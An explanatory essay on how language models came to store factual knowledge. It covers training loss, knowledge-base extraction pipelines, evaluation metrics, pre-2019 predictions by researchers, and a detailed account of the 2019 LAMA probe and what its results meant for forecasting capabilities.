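# Language models as knowledge bases: what researchers expected, what happened, and what it teaches about forecasting AI capabilities

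## Language models, knowledge bases and three kinds of surprise

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict missing or following words in text. A knowledge base is a database of facts, such as who wrote which book and where people were born. Between 2015 and 2020 researchers found that language models had also learned a large number of facts, and that they could often retrieve one just by giving the model an ordinary sentence with a gap to fill. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) gave the subject its usual name and called the models' ability to recall facts "surprisingly strong". The word "surprisingly" needs careful reading, because an ability can surprise people in more than one way.

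### Why predicting words rewards storing facts

When a model is trained on the sentence "Dante was born in Florence", it receives the first four words and assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of being the fifth. The penalty for a bad prediction, called the loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next word (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). With base-2 logarithms, the loss is 6 if the model gave "Florence" a probability of 1/64, and 1 if it gave it a probability of 1/2. Practitioners mostly use natural logarithms, which changes only the unit. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make "Florence" slightly more probable, and moves on to the next word. The text itself supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it.

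Some models fill gaps instead. BERT, the 2018 Google model used in much of the early work in this area, learned by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides, as in "Dante was born in ____ in the year 1265". A sentence with a blank like this is called a cloze statement, and researchers can also use it to test a finished model.

Much of what a language model learns to lower its loss has nothing to do with facts about the world. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a room that "wasn't just big", where a model can predict the next words, "it was enormous", by learning how the two adjectives relate. But they also give "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is", and grammar alone isn't enough to predict "Virginia Woolf". The Dante sentence also requires a fact. Grammar narrows the blank to a place or a date, and word counts make big cities more likely than villages, but neither is enough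 to predict Florence.

How much is that last step worth? Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, put the answer in a form that is easy to compute. Imagine a population in which half the people were born in Rome, a quarter in Florence and a quarter in Naples. A model that has learned these shares, and nothing about any individual, can do no better than predict the shares every time. Its average loss is

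½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5,

which is the entropy of the distribution. A model that knows everyone's birthplace can bring the loss down to zero. So, provided the preceding text doesn't give the answer away, any model that scores below 1.5 must hold some information about particular people in its parameters.

Zucchet and colleagues trained small models on biographies of invented people, each with a birthplace, an employer and four other attributes. They held back some phrasings about each person for the test, so that a model could not succeed by reciting a sentence it had seen. The loss fell quickly to the entropy of the attributes, the lowest level a model can reach without knowing which person has which attribute. It stayed there until the model began to link names to attributes. This plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. During it, the networks were forming the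 internal routes that carry information from a name to the position where the answer appears. When the researchers trained a new model but supplied these routes from a fully trained one, the plateau disappeared. The models began to give confident wrong answers about people who were not in the training data at the same time as they learned facts about those who were.

The picture is messier for models trained on real text. In *LensLapse*, Okada, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) tracked the predictions of a model with 70 million parameters for "The capital of Japan is the city of" across its saved training checkpoints. Early on, common words such as "the" dominated the predictions. "Tokyo" first became the top prediction at step 8,000, but it lost that place for most of the period between steps 12,000 and 56,000. By the end of training, at step 143,000, its probability had recovered to only 0.082.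 It was the top prediction at just 10 of the 38 checkpoints. This is one prompt and a very small model, but it suggests that a network doesn't always keep a fact once it has learned it.

The entropy argument needs no experiment, and anyone could have made it in 2015. It establishes that training creates an incentive to learn facts, but not whether a network of a given size has room for many of them, whether training will teach it the rare ones, or whether a user who asks a question in different words will get the fact back.

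### Knowledge bases and how they were filled

A knowledge base stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). *Machine Knowledge* (Weikum, Razniewski and colleagues, 2020), a long survey of the field, describes public knowledge bases with millions of entities and billions of statements, and company-owned ones with ten or a hundred times as many entities. Some attach dates to triples, recording for example that Bob Dylan was married to Sara Lownds from 1965 to 1977. Search engines rely heavily on knowledge bases. A query for "dylan protest songs" returns a list of songs, not just links, because the engine can look up the entity Bob Dylan and the songs connected to it.

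Weikum and colleagues think such a database should have a lower error rate than expert curators would achieve. Because the data is structured, engineers can write rules to catch errors. For example, a rule that every Grammy winner must be a musician will flag a new record listing Jeff Bezos as a winner.

People entered the contents of early projects such as Cyc and WordNet by hand, which limited their size. From the 2000s, researchers built systems that gathered facts automatically from web pages and text. For running text, they usually used a pipeline. *KnowledgeNet* (Mesquita, Cannaviccio and colleagues, 2019) includes a passage that illustrates what each part of the pipeline had to do. The passage introduces Gennaro Basile, an Italian painter born in Naples, and continues, "He settled at Brünn, in Moravia, and lived about 1756".

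Entity recognition finds the names in the text, here Gennaro Basile, Naples, Brünn and Moravia. Many systems add a component that identifies "He" as Basile. Entity linking then matches each name to a record in the database. This is difficult because a name often fits several records. Weikum and colleagues point out that "Hamlet" can mean the prince, his father, the play or a castle. Relation extraction identifies which relation, if any, the text expresses between two linked entities. Here it should yield (Gennaro Basile, residence, Moravia), but not a birthplace in Moravia.

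Each component was usually trained on examples that people had labelled. Mesquita and colleagues report that labelling took 3.9 minutes per sentence for a single relation, counting the second annotator and any tiebreaks. At that rate, their 9,073 sentences, which cover only 15 relations, represent about 590 hours of work. The larger TACRED collection has 106,264 examples for 41 relations, and about 80% of those are examples of no relation. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, call labelling on this scale "extremely expensive" and add that the resulting systems transfer badly to other kinds of text. They also describe a less laborious method, which starts with the roughly 100,000 birthplaces already in a knowledge base, finds sentences that mention both a person and their birthplace, such as Einstein and Ulm, and treats those sentences as examples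 of how writers express a birthplace. This works, though noisily, and it requires a well-stocked knowledge base to begin with.

Errors also compounded across components. If three components are each right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three are right only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Mesquita and colleagues measured the effect in a standard pipeline modelled on the winner of a 2015 competition. Only about a third of the facts in the text reached the relation extractor with the correct links attached, so even a perfect extractor could not have recovered the rest. On F1, which combines how many of the facts a system finds with how many of its findings are right, the pipeline scored 0.28, their best system 0.50 and a human annotator 0.82.

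Fixing one component would not have been enough. *Better Call the Plumber* (2021) breaks down another pipeline's errors: 34% came from extracting candidate triples from the text, 27% from matching relations to the database, 22% from working out what words like "he" refer to, and 18% from entity linking. Some groups rearranged the steps or let them share information, and *GenIE* (2021) reports significant gains from the sharing.

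Petroni and colleagues found the alternative attractive because a language model needs no labelled facts and no list of relations fixed in advance. One writes "Dante was born in ____" and reads off the answer. They tested whether such answers were right with the LAMA probe, which used the two older technologies as baselines.

### Open and closed books, and two ways of keeping score

*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) uses a comparison with exams to explain two ways of asking a machine factual questions. In open-book question answering, the system may search an outside source, such as Wikipedia, before it answers. In closed-book question answering, it gets only the question, so any fact in its answer has to come from its parameters. Researchers call such facts parametric knowledge. (In reading comprehension, an easier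 task, the system receives the passage that contains the answer.) Only the closed-book setting measures what a model has stored, so Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned their models, training them further on example questions, without showing them any documents.

The usual score for such answers is exact match, the share of questions on which the model's answer equals a reference answer. Before comparing the two, the scorer puts both in lower case and removes articles, punctuation and extra spaces. Suppose the reference answers to four questions are "Florence", "Virginia Woolf", "April 15" and "Naples", and the model replies "florence.", "Virginia Woolf", "April 15th" and "Rome". The first two match and the others don't, so exact match is 50%. A human marker would also have accepted "April 15th" and given 75%.

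Exact-match scores are best read as low estimates, at least for models that compose their answers freely instead of copying them out of a document. Roberts and colleagues reviewed 150 answers that exact match had counted as wrong and judged only 62% of them to be actually wrong. Twenty were correct but worded differently from the reference answers. Another twenty were reasonable answers missing from the reference list. For example, when asked where the US launches space shuttles from, the model named a launch pad at the Kennedy Space Center, but the only accepted answer was "Florida". Seventeen questions had no definite answer without a date or some other context.

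Precision at k suits cloze statements, where the model ranks candidate words for a blank. For one fact, it is 1 if the right word is among the model's top k candidates and 0 otherwise, and the test score is the average over all facts. Petroni and colleagues give examples from BERT. For the place where the composer Adolphe Adam died, the model correctly ranked Paris first. For the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, it ranked Rome first and Florence, the right answer, second. For the footballer Dani Alves's team, its top five candidates were Santos, Porto, Sporting, Brazil and Portugal, which did not include the expected answer, Barcelona. Over these three facts, precision at 1 is one third and precision at 5 is two thirds.

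The choice of k therefore matters a great deal. Precision at 10 gives full credit even when the model's first nine guesses are wrong, so a score of 57% on it is a weaker result than an exact match of 57%. Researchers can use high values of k to detect some trace of a fact in the network, but a user who wants to know where Conti was born needs the first guess to be right, which is what k = 1 measures.

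### Unplanned, unpredicted, unmeasured

A capability surprise occurs when a model shows an ability that its builders or informed observers had not planned, predicted or measured. People tend not to distinguish these three kinds of surprise.

A firm trains a language model on cookery books, and the model learns to convert cups of flour into grams. If nobody trained it to do conversions, but an engineer had predicted in writing that it would learn them from recipes listing both units, and the team tested for the skill from the first week, the ability was unplanned but predicted and measured. If the firm added conversion tables to the training text as a long shot and tested every week, but everyone who recorded a forecast expected this to fail, the ability was planned and measured but unpredicted. If the firm added the tables and everyone expected success, but nobody checked until a customer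 tried a conversion a year after release, the ability was planned and predicted but unmeasured.

Published discussions tend to stress one sense or another. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) is mainly about the unpredicted. Its central observation is that a model's average loss falls predictably as developers scale it up, while specific abilities emerge unpredictably. For example, learning where Dante was born barely changes a model's average loss over billions of words, so a forecaster who predicts that loss correctly may still have no idea which facts the model will know. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) collects abilities that had appeared only above a certain scale and also calls them unpredictable.

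*Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) discusses unmeasured abilities. Users of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, found that it could work through problems step by step. Its developers had not known this, and no known evaluation could have ruled out such a discovery in advance.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) contains the closest published equivalent of the threefold split. It separates claims about sharp improvement with scale, claims about abilities that nobody specifically trained, and claims that models form an internal picture of the world. The second group corresponds to unplanned abilities. The first is different from unpredicted abilities, because people can forecast a sharp improvement and fail to forecast a smooth one. The paper also notes that claims of emergence usually assume the model isn't just drawing on memorised training data. That assumption is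 hard to apply to factual recall, where memory is the ability in question. A better distinction here is the one Zucchet and colleagues draw between remembering a particular sentence and storing the information in a form the model can still use when the wording changes.

Each kind of surprise calls for different evidence. If an ability was merely unmeasured, more testing is the remedy, and researchers can often settle the question by running a new test on an old model. If it was unpredicted, earlier testing would have revealed it sooner but still surprised people, so researchers can check what people wrote before the result came in. If it was unplanned, they can check the training objective and the builders' stated aims, which may not match.

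There seems to be disagreement about whether factual recall in language models was "unplanned". Word prediction was not designed to fill a database, but every sentence about Dante's birthplace is a training example for that fact. Whether recall was "unpredicted" depends on what researchers had written before the 2019 LAMA probe and the closed-book results that followed it. Whether it was "unmeasured" depends on whether earlier models already held facts that nobody had tested for.

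## What researchers expected before 2019

Researchers had been finding facts in text-trained networks for several years before the LAMA probe, but they disagreed about what this meant. Some, mostly at Google, thought networks were already absorbing knowledge of the world from text and that larger networks would absorb more. Others thought the amount would stay small, and built models that could copy facts from a knowledge base. Both groups wrote down their expectations, usually in only a sentence or two of an introduction or conclusion.

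### Capital cities in word vectors

Word vectors showed early signs of containing facts. A word vector is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents a word. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced a way of training them called skip-gram, which adjusts each word's vector until it is good at predicting the words nearby. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. The paper reported that, "somewhat surprisingly", simple arithmetic on the vectors could also answer questions. For example, subtracting the vector for France from the vector for Paris and adding the vector for Italy gives a vector whose nearest word is Rome.

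Their published examples include some odd mistakes. Given the pair Microsoft and Ballmer, the vectors correctly matched Apple with Jobs, but they matched IBM with McNealy, who ran Sun Microsystems, and Google with Yahoo. The method found the chemical symbols for zinc and gold but returned "plutonium" for uranium. The researchers estimated that their table of examples would score only about 60% under exact matching. Even so, they mentioned work already under way that used the vectors to add facts to knowledge bases and check existing ones.

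*Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) explained why adding word vectors works. Each vector represents the contexts in which a word appears, so the sum of two vectors lies close to words that fit both sets of contexts. "Vietnam" plus "capital" gives Hanoi. "Russian" plus "river" gives Moscow first and the Volga second, which shows that a strongly associated word can rank above the right answer. When the researchers plotted countries and their capitals, the pairs lined up in a regular pattern, although the model had been given no explicit information about what a capital was.

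It's less clear how much factual knowledge this showed. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) reports that country and capital pairs made up 56.7% of the semantic questions in the 2013 test, so a good score mostly reflected success with capitals. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) attributes part of the success on encyclopaedic relations to words of the same category clustering together. If countries sit in one region and capitals in another, adding the difference between the vectors for Paris and France to the vector for Italy gives a point among the capitals, and Rome only has to be the nearest capital to that point. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports an attempt to predict the coordinates of places from word vectors. With one widely used set of vectors, the median error was 2,879 kilometres. The estimates could separate distant countries such as Norway and Zimbabwe,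 but barely distinguished places within the same country, such as Oslo and Bergen.

In the first 2013 comparison, word vectors from a recurrent language model scored 9% on the semantic questions, while skip-gram vectors trained on the same text scored 55%. (A recurrent network reads one word at a time and carries a running summary forward.) That comparison gave little reason to expect a language model to become a store of facts.

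Some researchers regarded stored associations as a nuisance. *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015) tested whether models could find answers in a news article, but a model that only counted word sequences in the Daily Mail would guess "cancer" when asked what something might cure. To prevent such guesses, the paper replaced the names in each article with markers and kept shuffling the markers. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) applies a similar method to a whole pre-training corpus to keep facts out of the parameters, though it misses 10–13% of the names.

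### Answers from film subtitles

In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) trained a recurrent network on 62 million sentences of film subtitles to predict each line from the one before. When they asked it questions, it said that a cat has four legs, a spider has three, Skywalker is a hero and Bill Clinton is a billionaire. Most of the questions did not appear in the training data. Vinyals and Le were surprised that the model could answer them with no component for representing knowledge apart from its parameters.

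Vinyals and Le asked four people to compare the model with CleverBot, an older chatbot that they describe as rule-based, on 200 questions, but did not count how many factual answers were right. The judges preferred the new model on 97 questions and CleverBot on 60. But people can prefer a chatbot for reasons other than accuracy. CleverBot correctly named two Skywalkers, Anakin and Luke, and gave centipedes between 30 and 200 legs, while the neural model gave them eight. Vinyals and Le had mixed views themselves, and earlier in the paper they call the lack of general world knowledge an "obvious limitation" of this kind of model.

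A year later, *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues, 2016) made a more confident claim. Its introduction says that good language models "distill a fair amount of information about the knowledge" in a corpus, and cites the subtitle chatbot and a similar system as evidence. The paper's experiments measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 30 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely words. The experiments reduced the best single-model perplexity on a billion-word benchmark from 51.3 to 30.0, and larger networks did better. The paper reports no test of factual questions.

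*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) makes the most direct case for size. It calls model capacity "critical for absorbing the vast quantities of knowledge" in training text, and describes networks with up to 137 billion parameters. But it again tested them on language modelling and translation. Noam Shazeer, one of Jozefowicz's co-authors, later worked with Roberts and Raffel on the 2020 closed-book study, which did test large models on factual questions.

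### Four reasons for doubt

Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2016), in *A Neural Knowledge Language Model*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same chatbots. They accepted that models trained on a very large corpus had shown some factual knowledge, but doubted that more text and more parameters would be enough. They wrote that this approach "hardly results in a good knowledge language model". They gave four reasons, some of which have held up much better than others: large vocabularies require a lot of computation, most names are rare, knowledge changes, and models need to reason.

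A recurrent language model has to score every word in its vocabulary each time it predicts one, so a bigger vocabulary means more computation. In their main experiments, Ahn and colleagues kept the 10,000 most common words and replaced every other word with a single "unknown" marker. This tends to remove the words that carry the facts. In their example, a sentence about Kanye West loses his profession, his wife's name and the title of his album.

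Engineers have since solved this problem. Jozefowicz and colleagues had already trained models with a vocabulary of almost 800,000 words. During training, they compared the right word with a sample of 8,192 others instead of the whole vocabulary, which took about a hundredth of the computation. Most later models, including BERT and GPT-2, split words into pieces. Such a model might write "Latrobe" as "Lat" followed by "robe", so a few tens of thousands of pieces are enough to spell any name.

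The doubters' main concern was that a model could learn to spell a name without learning anything about the person. They cited Zipf's law, by which a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. If the most common word makes up 6% of a corpus of 1.5 million words, the size Ahn and colleagues used, it appears 90,000 times, while the word ranked 30,000th appears about three times, which gives a model little to learn from. Ahn and colleagues' results were consistent with this. When they expanded the ordinary model's vocabulary from 5,000 words to 40,000, it produced the "unknown" marker about a quarter as often, but its predictions hardly improved on a measure that gives little credit for predicting the marker.

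More text helps with any particular name. In a corpus of a billion words, the same calculation gives the 30,000th word about 2,000 appearances. But a bigger corpus also brings in new names that appear only once or twice, so some names are always rare. A weaker form of the argument therefore still holds. Larger models and corpora made many facts learnable, but later measurements confirmed that models do worst on the facts that appear least often in their training data.

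The argument from changing facts still holds in full for knowledge stored in a model's parameters. A model whose training ended last month can't know the result of yesterday's baseball game. Like a printed encyclopaedia, it can only be so up to date, but this has little bearing on how many facts it can hold. One remedy is to give the model text to read. In *A Knowledge-Grounded Neural Conversation Model*, Ghazvininejad, Brockett and colleagues (2017) gave a chatbot outside facts along with the conversation, and human judges found its replies significantly more informative.

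Ahn and colleagues used Barack Obama's age as an example of reasoning. They wrote that his birth year might appear many times in a model's training text, but one would not expect the model to complete "Barack Obama's age is ____", even though the age is a simple reformulation of the birth year. Today's large models can easily subtract 1961 from the current year, but they can't reliably determine the current year unless someone provides it, so the problem also involves another changing fact. Ahn and colleagues say in a footnote that they did not study reasoning, and they offered the example only to show where explicitly stored facts might help.

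Only the argument about rare names directly concerns how much a bigger model would learn from more text, and their experiment was too small to settle it. Vinyals and Le's subtitles contained about 600 times as many words as the corpus used in that experiment.

### Copying names from a knowledge graph

Ahn and colleagues built a model that could copy names from a knowledge graph, which is a knowledge base seen as a network of entities joined by relations. They paired the opening paragraphs of 10,000 film actors' Wikipedia articles with facts from Freebase, a public knowledge base. A program then matched words to facts. In "Rogers was born in Latrobe, Pennsylvania in 1928", it linked "Latrobe" and "Pennsylvania" to Fred Rogers's place of birth, and "1928" to his year of birth. It marked words such as "was" and "in" as belonging to no fact.

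To write each new word, the model first updates its running summary with the previous word and the fact behind it. It then selects the most relevant fact, or the option "not a fact". Next it predicts whether the word should come from its ordinary vocabulary or from the selected fact. If the word should come from the fact, the model predicts a position in the fact and copies the word there. It can therefore write "Latrobe" without having seen the word before, because it only needs to predict that the first word of the birthplace comes next.

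On the version of perplexity that penalises the "unknown" marker (lower is better), this model scored 48.7 and an ordinary recurrent model scored 107.0. Most of the gain came from copying, since the score rose to 102.1 when the researchers kept the facts but switched copying off. They could also edit the model's knowledge without retraining it. When they changed the actress Louise Allbritton's birthplace in the database from Oklahoma to Chicago, the model wrote "Chicago". But gaps in the database caused errors. Allbritton died in Mexico, but her place of death was missing, so the model wrote that she had died in Oklahoma. Someone also had to tell the model in advance whom the text was about.

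Other groups also wanted to store facts outside the network. *Hierarchical Memory Networks* (2016) recommends an external memory, an idea that goes back to Weston and colleagues' memory networks of 2014. *Recent Advances in Deep Learning Based Dialogue Systems* (2021) gives the usual justification, which is that a recurrent network's own memory is too small and does not keep facts apart. This reasonably describes the running summary that the network keeps while it reads, but it doesn't show that the parameters, where later models stored their facts, are too small.

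In June 2019, a few months before the LAMA results, *Barack's Wife Hillary* (Logan et al.) extended the copying approach to text on any subject. At each step, its model mentions a new entity, mentions one related to an entity already in the text, or writes an ordinary word. For example, after writing that the video game Super Mario Land was "published by", it can follow the "publisher" relation from the game in the graph and copy "Nintendo". It then adds the facts about Nintendo to the set it can draw from. Trained on 600 Wikipedia articles linked to the knowledge base Wikidata, the model reached a perplexity of 44.1, against 74.8 for a strong recurrent model.

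They also tested whether models could complete sentences such as "Barack Obama was born on ____", covering six types of fact. The recurrent model's first choice was never right. The small version of GPT-2, a newer model trained on over eight million documents, was right 15.3% of the time on average, and the copying model 29.3%. Results varied widely by type of fact. The copying model was right 85% of the time on birthplaces, compared with 14% for GPT-2, but 4% of the time on naming the state a city is in, compared with 62% for GPT-2.

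In Logan and colleagues' own results, GPT-2 named the right state for most cities without a database, so their conclusion that existing language models "are unable to generate factually correct text about real-world entities" was too strong. They probably also underestimated GPT-2's accuracy, because they judged only the first word each model produced. When GPT-2 continued "The capital of India is" with "the", they counted it as an error, though the model could have gone on to write "the city of New Delhi".

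### The argument over common sense

Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, tested a different kind of knowledge, the everyday kind that writers seldom state. They used Winograd schemas, questions about what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. Trinh and Le replaced "it" with each candidate and used a language model to calculate which sentence was more probable. Scoring only the words after the replacement worked better, because otherwise the sentence with "trophy" might score lower just because the word is rare.

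A combination of 14 models got 63.7% of the questions right. The previous best was 52.8%, and guessing gives 50%. Trinh and Le had trained four of the models on web documents selected for their overlap with the wording of the test questions, though not with the answers. Without those four, the score was 61.5%, still above the previous best. Trinh and Le cited the 2013 word vectors as a precedent and wrote that language models "can capture many aspects of natural language and the world's knowledge".

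Saba (2018), in *Is there a 'Simple' Machine Learning Method for Commonsense Reasoning?*, replied that no method based on data could succeed. One of his arguments was that swapping "because" for "although" changes what "it" means but leaves the probabilities almost the same. He could have tested this claim on a trained model, but he reports no measurements. His main argument was about words that the text leaves out. If Dave wants to be a guitarist because "it" is a great-sounding instrument, "it" means the guitar, which the sentence never mentions, so Saba held that the necessary probabilities are undefined. This is a fair objection to Trinh and Le's procedure, which needs a list of candidates, but it doesn't rule out language models in general. A model can assign a probability to "guitar" whether or not the word has appeared, and "guitarist" is a strong clue.

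Within four years, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) appeared. However, passing that test did not settle whether models had common sense. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Li and colleagues, 2021) used tests designed so that models could not exploit superficial cues in the questions. It found that neither using larger models nor providing a few worked examples was enough to reach human-level performance.

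### Predictions without numbers

These positions would have been hard to turn into a bet in 2018, because neither side named a test, a score, a model size or a year. The optimists said that a model contains "a fair amount" of a corpus's knowledge, and the doubters said that scale "hardly" produces a good knowledge model. A model that answers a third of trivia questions correctly would fit both claims. Trinh and Le came closest to a forecast when they anticipated that their technique would be "a strong building block for future systems", but they did not say which systems, or when. Saba's claim was easier to refute, because a single success would be enough, but it had no date either.

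A checkable forecast would have looked more like this: "By the end of 2020, a model with ten billion parameters, trained only on text, will answer at least 30% of the questions in this trivia set without looking anything up." Question sets existed, and Jozefowicz and colleagues had shown how perplexity fell as models grew. But no one had tested a series of increasingly large models on the same factual questions, which would have given researchers a trend to extrapolate.

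Access to computing power may explain part of the disagreement. The two word-vector papers, the subtitle chatbot, the billion-word study and the Winograd experiment all came from Google, where researchers could train on a billion words or more. Ahn's and Logan's groups, based mainly at universities, trained their own models on about two million words or fewer. A network trained on that little text learns few facts.

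By 2018, several researchers had written that language models pick up knowledge from text, and some had said that model size matters. None of them had predicted how much a model of a given size would know.

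## The LAMA probe of 2019

In September 2019, Petroni and colleagues at Facebook AI Research and University College London published LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), a shared test of the kind that earlier arguments had lacked. It contains about 51,000 facts. They evaluated six existing language models on it without further training and compared them with conventional systems that extract facts from text. On one set of facts, the larger version of BERT beat an extraction system that had been given the relevant sentences. On a bigger set, it came within two percentage points of that system.

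### From a fact to a score

Under LAMA's working definition, a model knows a fact if it can fill in the blank in a sentence that expresses the fact. An example is the triple (Mammootty, native language, Malayalam), about an Indian film actor. Petroni and colleagues wrote one template by hand for each relation, in this case "The native language of [subject] is [object]". Inserting the actor's name and hiding the object gives "The native language of Mammootty is ____".

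BERT then assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary. The test excludes entries outside a fixed list of about 21,000 and ranks the rest. BERT-large, the bigger of the two BERT models in the study, ranked Malayalam first with a probability of about 0.82. Tamil came second with 0.12 and Telugu third with less than 0.01. The top word matches the expected answer, so this fact scores 1.

BERT-large scored 0 on "JDK is developed by ____". The JDK is a kit for writing Java programs, and the expected answer is Oracle. BERT-large ranked IBM first, with a probability of about 0.14, followed by Intel, Microsoft, HP and Nokia. All five are technology companies, and the researchers found that BERT-large's wrong answers were generally of the right type. The low probability was also typical of wrong answers, and BERT-large's first choice was right more often when its probability was higher.

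The main score is precision at 1, which counts only a model's first choice. The researchers calculated it for each relation and then averaged across relations, so a relation with 200 facts counts as much as one with 1,000. When a question had several right answers, such as which countries Kenya has diplomatic relations with, they removed the known answers other than the one being tested before ranking, so that a model would not lose a point for ranking one of them first.

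The models had vocabularies of very different sizes, about 800,000 words for ELMo (a recurrent model from 2018) and 30,000 for BERT. Ranking the right word first is harder among 800,000 candidates than among 30,000, so the researchers let every model choose only from the 21,000 entries that all the vocabularies had in common.

### Where the facts came from

The smaller set of encyclopaedic facts, Google-RE, was extracted from Wikipedia by hand. LAMA uses 5,527 of these facts, each giving a person's birthplace, date of birth or place of death. The larger set, T-REx, has 34,039 facts from the knowledge base Wikidata. They cover 41 relations, including official languages, record labels and the positions of football players, with at most 1,000 facts for each.

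Both sets link each fact to a piece of Wikipedia text that states it. People made these links for Google-RE. A program made them for T-REx, and its creators reported an accuracy of 97.8% on a test sample. *KAMEL* (Kalo and Fichtel, 2022), a later and harder probe, calls the quality of T-REx rather low because the tool that recognised entities in the text made too many mistakes.

ConceptNet supplied 11,458 commonsense facts, such as that ravens can fly. For each fact, the researchers found an existing sentence that contained both the subject and the object, and hid the object, rather than writing a template. The last source was SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions. The researchers chose 305 that made sense without the accompanying passage and turned each into a statement by hand, so that "Who developed the theory of relativity?" became "The theory of relativity was developed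 by ____".

### Six models and three rivals

Two of the six models, fairseq-fconv and Transformer-XL, were trained on only 103 million words of Wikipedia. One version of ELMo was trained on 800 million words of news, and the other on 5.5 billion words of news and Wikipedia. BERT-base and BERT-large, with 110 million and 340 million parameters, were both trained on 3.3 billion words of Wikipedia and books. The researchers left out GPT-2 because OpenAI had not released the large version, and the small one had done very badly on another set of factual questions.

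To judge these models' scores, the researchers compared them with baselines. The simplest baseline ignores the subject and always gives the most common answers for the relation. If most of the places in the test are in Canada, it answers "Canada" every time.

The main baseline was a relation extractor that Sorokin and Gurevych had published in 2017. Petroni and colleagues ran it on the Wikipedia sentences that state the test facts, built a knowledge base from its output, and looked up the answers there. When it linked names to entities by simple text matching, it scored 1.2% on Google-RE and 6.1% on T-REx. They then added an oracle that supplied the correct entities, so the extractor only had to detect the right relation. For example, if its output for "Dante, a native of Florence, died in Ravenna" was that Dante was born in Ravenna, this counted as correct, because the extractor had detected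 that the sentence gives a birthplace and the oracle supplied Dante and Florence.

For the SQuAD questions, BERT was compared with DrQA, a question-answering system from 2017 that searches Wikipedia for relevant articles and then uses a neural network to find the answer in them. That network had been trained on other SQuAD questions, while BERT had not been trained on questions.

### The results

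The table shows precision at 1, in per cent.

| Source | Facts | Most common answer | Extractor with oracle | DrQA | Best model other than BERT | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 5,527 | 4.4 | 7.6 | – | 3.0 | 10.5 |
| T-REx | 34,039 | 22.0 | 33.8 | – | 18.3 | 32.3 |
| ConceptNet | 11,458 | 4.8 | – | – | 6.2 | 19.2 |
| SQuAD | 305 | – | – | 37.5 | 4.3 | 17.4 |

BERT-large was the best language model on all four sources. BERT-base was not far behind, and the other four models trailed both by a wide margin. On T-REx, those four did worse than the baseline that ignores the subject. BERT-large still got about two in three T-REx facts and nine in ten Google-RE facts wrong. It gave the right answer for 16.1% of birthplaces but only 1.4% of dates of birth.

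Its T-REx score also varied greatly with the kind of relation. In a one-to-one relation, such as that between countries and capitals, each subject has one object and each object one subject. BERT-large scored 74.5% on these, against 10.0% for the extractor with its oracle. On many-to-many relations, such as diplomatic ties, BERT-large scored 24.3% and the extractor 36.7%. The one-to-one score comes from just two relations and 937 facts, and without them BERT-large's overall average would fall from 32.3% to 30.1%. Capitals had also been the best-known success of the 2013 word vectors, so the one-to-one score was the least novel part of the result.

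On the SQuAD questions, DrQA's first answer was right more than twice as often as BERT-large's. The gap was smaller when a right answer anywhere in the top ten counted, with BERT-large scoring 57.1% and DrQA 63.5%. The researchers called this gap "remarkably small", and the abstract says that BERT does "remarkably well" on such questions. BERT-large's first answer was right for about 53 of the 305 questions, and its top ten included the right answer for about 174. Its results on T-REx also improved when more candidates counted, with the right word in its top ten for about 60% of facts and in its top 100 for about 80%.

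### Why the researchers were surprised

BERT-large scored 2.9 points higher than the extractor on Google-RE, a result Petroni and colleagues found "particularly surprising." The extractor had received at least one sentence stating each fact in the test, and an oracle had corrected its mistakes about names. BERT-large had no text to consult. It had probably seen the same sentences during training, but they were among 3.3 billion words, and it had not been trained specifically to recall facts such as birthplaces.

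This comparison may reveal as much about the extractor as about BERT. Even with the right sentence and the oracle, the extractor found only 1.9% of dates of birth, which an ordinary reader would find in nearly every case. In *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020) later gave BERT-large the Wikipedia passage that accompanies each fact, and it got 98.1% of the dates of birth right and 78.0% of Google-RE overall. They also tested DrQA on the same facts by rewriting the templates as questions. DrQA had to find its own articles and scored 43.3%, four times BERT-large's score from memory. So BERT-large had beaten a weak reader of Google-RE, and a better one was already available in 2019.

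The T-REx result, which covers a broad range of relations, has held up better. DrQA, which could search all of Wikipedia, scored 25.8%, while BERT-large scored 32.3% using only its parameters. Anyone who believed in 2018 that networks could hold very few facts should have found this hard to explain.

The models' makers had not planned for this ability, and the result did not depend on a new model. Google had released BERT in 2018, so any facts LAMA found in it had been there for months. The paper calls the ability surprising but does not record what scores its authors had expected, so it's hard to tell how far off they were.

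### What a right answer shows

BERT-large led on Google-RE, but the researchers warned that this "does not mean it does so for the right reasons". It may only have learned which names and places tend to appear together. If "Dante" and "Florence" appear together in thousands of sentences, a network can learn to produce "Florence" after "Dante" without representing anything about birth. It would then also tend to answer "Florence" when asked where Dante died, although he died in Ravenna.

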